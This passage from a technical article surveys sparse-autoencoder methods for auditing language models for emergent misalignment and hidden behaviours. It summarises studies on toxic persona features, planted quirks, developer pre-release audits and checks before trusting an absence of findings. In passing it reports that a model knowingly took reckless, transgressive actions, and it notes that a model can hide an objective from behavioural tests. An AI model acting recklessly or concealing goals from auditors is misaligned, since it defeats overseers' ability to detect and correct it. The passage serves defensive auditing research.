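*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) used this kind of ranking to study why training on narrow bad data, such as insecure code, can make a model harmful in unrelated conversations. The researchers compared GPT-4o before and after such training, using an SAE with 2.1 million features. For each of 1,000 features with large increases in activation, they added the feature's direction to the model's activations to see whether it caused harmful answers. Of the ten features that controlled the behaviour most strongly, the most influential represented a "toxic persona", and several others represented sarcasm.

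The toxic persona feature ranked 10th by increase. The other nine features ranked between 31st and 573rd, so a list of the 50 largest increases would have included only two of the ten. Ranking by difference reduced 2.1 million features to a manageable number, but finding the important ones still required the causal test.

The comparison also gave an early warning, because the toxic persona feature was already substantially more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the model still scored 0% on the misalignment test. Misalignment first appeared at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

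Wang and colleagues describe this as a relatively easy audit. They already knew the behaviour, had prompts that brought it out, and compared two models separated by a short, narrow round of training. When they repeated the first ranking using only prompts from the training data instead of the misalignment prompts, four persona features were still among the top 100. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) later compared four open-weight models before and after training and found increases in similar features, for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation.

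Comparing SAE activations has a blind spot. A feature that stays below the sparsity cutoff in both versions has an activation of zero in both, so its difference is zero too. *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) used a method that avoids this. It subtracts the average activation vectors of the two models and then looks for dictionary directions that point the same way:

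$$\delta = \bar x^{\text{after}} - \bar x^{\text{before}}, \qquad \text{score}_i = \cos(\delta, u_i)$$

No sparsity rule applies, so a feature can score highly without ever being selected. A constant offset shared by both models cancels exactly. All the activations came from the token just before the model's answer, which also avoids mixing long vectors at some positions with ordinary ones at others.

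In Llama-3.1-8B, ten features judged relevant to misalignment had cosines between 0.079 and 0.134. For comparison, if all 131,072 dictionary directions were random, the highest cosine would typically be about 0.07. Deleting the ten features significantly reduced harmful answers but did not eliminate them. The method can recover a feature that the SAE failed to select, but only if the dictionary contains a direction close to the concept.

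Szablewski and colleagues give the clearest evidence that ranking features by difference isn't enough. They trained versions of Gemma 3 1B to have harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian dishes in discussions of food or mentioning submarines in discussions of the military. They took up to 150 features with the largest increases over the original model and had a language model judge which feature descriptions related to the quirk. To estimate how many would seem related by chance, they applied the judge for one quirk to models trained to have a different quirk.

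On 50 prompts unrelated to the quirks, only 1 of 12 models exceeded the chance threshold, with 6.2% of features related to the quirk against a threshold of 5.7%. On prompts about the quirk's subject, all five submarine models exceeded the threshold, but only one of the seven Italian food models did, and on only one of two measures. The choice of prompts mattered a great deal, and an auditor who doesn't know the quirk can't choose them by subject. The thresholds are rough because each came from seven comparison scores.

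Outliers may have contributed to this result. The dictionary came from Gemma Scope 2, the public collection in which Delisle and Tan found a dominant direction that accounted for about half the variance. Szablewski and colleagues also took each feature's highest activation on any token of a prompt, so a single long vector could determine the value for the whole prompt. But they used one layer of one small model and didn't test for outliers. The quirks may instead have had little effect on unrelated text.

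### What developers use before release

Anthropic was still using SAEs in pre-release audits in 2026. Its *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*, published that April, includes a section on the model's internals. According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of that work, Anthropic trained an SAE on a snapshot of the model from late in its training, at a point about two-thirds of the way through its layers. The SAE's features included "strategic manipulation", "avoiding suspicion" and "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Using a late snapshot makes the dictionary more likely to include concepts the model learned late.

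Anthropic used gradients to find the features that mattered to the model's behaviour. A common version of this method scores each feature as

$$\text{attribution}_i = z_i\,(u_i \cdot \nabla_x m)$$

where $m$ is some measure of the output, such as the probability of a particular answer, and $\nabla_x m$ is its gradient with respect to the activation. A feature with an activation of 1 and a gradient of 3 along its direction outranks one with an activation of 20 and a gradient of 0.1. This lets a faint but influential feature rise in the ranking. But size still counts, and two large features that cancel each other can both receive large scores with opposite signs.

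SAEs are now one tool among several. In its audit of Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic also used natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes an activation in text and a second model learns to rebuild the activation from that text. Anthropic reports that interpretability analyses of its later Mythos 5 model indicated the model was aware that some of its reckless actions were transgressive, but it doesn't attribute this finding to a particular method in the system card's summary.

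Other developers have moved further from SAEs. *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* (Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's shift from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer models towards more pragmatic methods, after studies in which SAEs did worse than simple classifiers. Seth and Sankarapu argue that behavioural tests can't rule out a hidden objective, because a model that conceals one can give the same answers as a model without one. They recommend three kinds of internal evidence: linear classifiers (probes), activation patching (copying activations from one run into another), and comparisons before and after training.

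Probes need labelled examples, so SAEs remain attractive when the auditor doesn't know what to look for. Comparing models can also help in that situation. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) compares sparse features across a panel of reference models instead of a single pair.

### Checks before trusting an absence

An auditor who finds no sign of a behaviour can run five checks on the dictionary, using the same prompts as the audit. The thresholds below are rough guides based on the experiments described earlier, not established standards.

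| Check | What to measure | Warning sign | Possible response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PC1 share | Variance along the dominant direction, with and without the first token | Above 50%, where the content error can be more than twice the reported error | Leave PC1-aligned features out of the ranking |
| Outlier severity | $\gamma$, after scaling all tokens to the same length | Above about 3 in a dictionary trained without centring | Use a centred dictionary |
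| Content error | The share of variance outside PC1 that the SAE fails to rebuild | Much higher than the reported error, or high on these prompts in particular | Train on text closer to the audit's subject, or use raw activations as well |
| Firing by token length | The share of each feature's activations that fall on the longest quarter of tokens | Far above 25% for many top features | Rank by cosine, or examine long tokens separately |
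| Distance to the cutoff | The gap between a feature's score and the lowest score that survives | Relevant features just below the cutoff | Read scores from before selection, averaged over paraphrases |

The auditor can run the first four checks without guessing what the hidden behaviour is. The fifth requires candidate features, which the auditor can find by searching the feature descriptions, although those descriptions may be wrong. A dictionary can pass every check and still lack a feature for a rare concept.

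*When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) suggests inserting the SAE's reconstruction into the model as a further test. If the model's answers to the audit's prompts change, the reconstruction has lost or distorted something the model uses. If they stay the same, the information may still be spread over many features that no auditor would read together.

The most direct check is to run the whole procedure on models with known hidden behaviours, such as those in *AuditBench*, and count how many it finds. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a certain kind of behaviour, and the procedure never raises false alarms. If the procedure detects 90% of such behaviours, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 1%. If it detects half, the chance falls only to about 5%, and if it detects one in ten, to about 9%. A detection rate measured on planted behaviours applies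 only if they are as faint and rare as the one the auditor is worried about.
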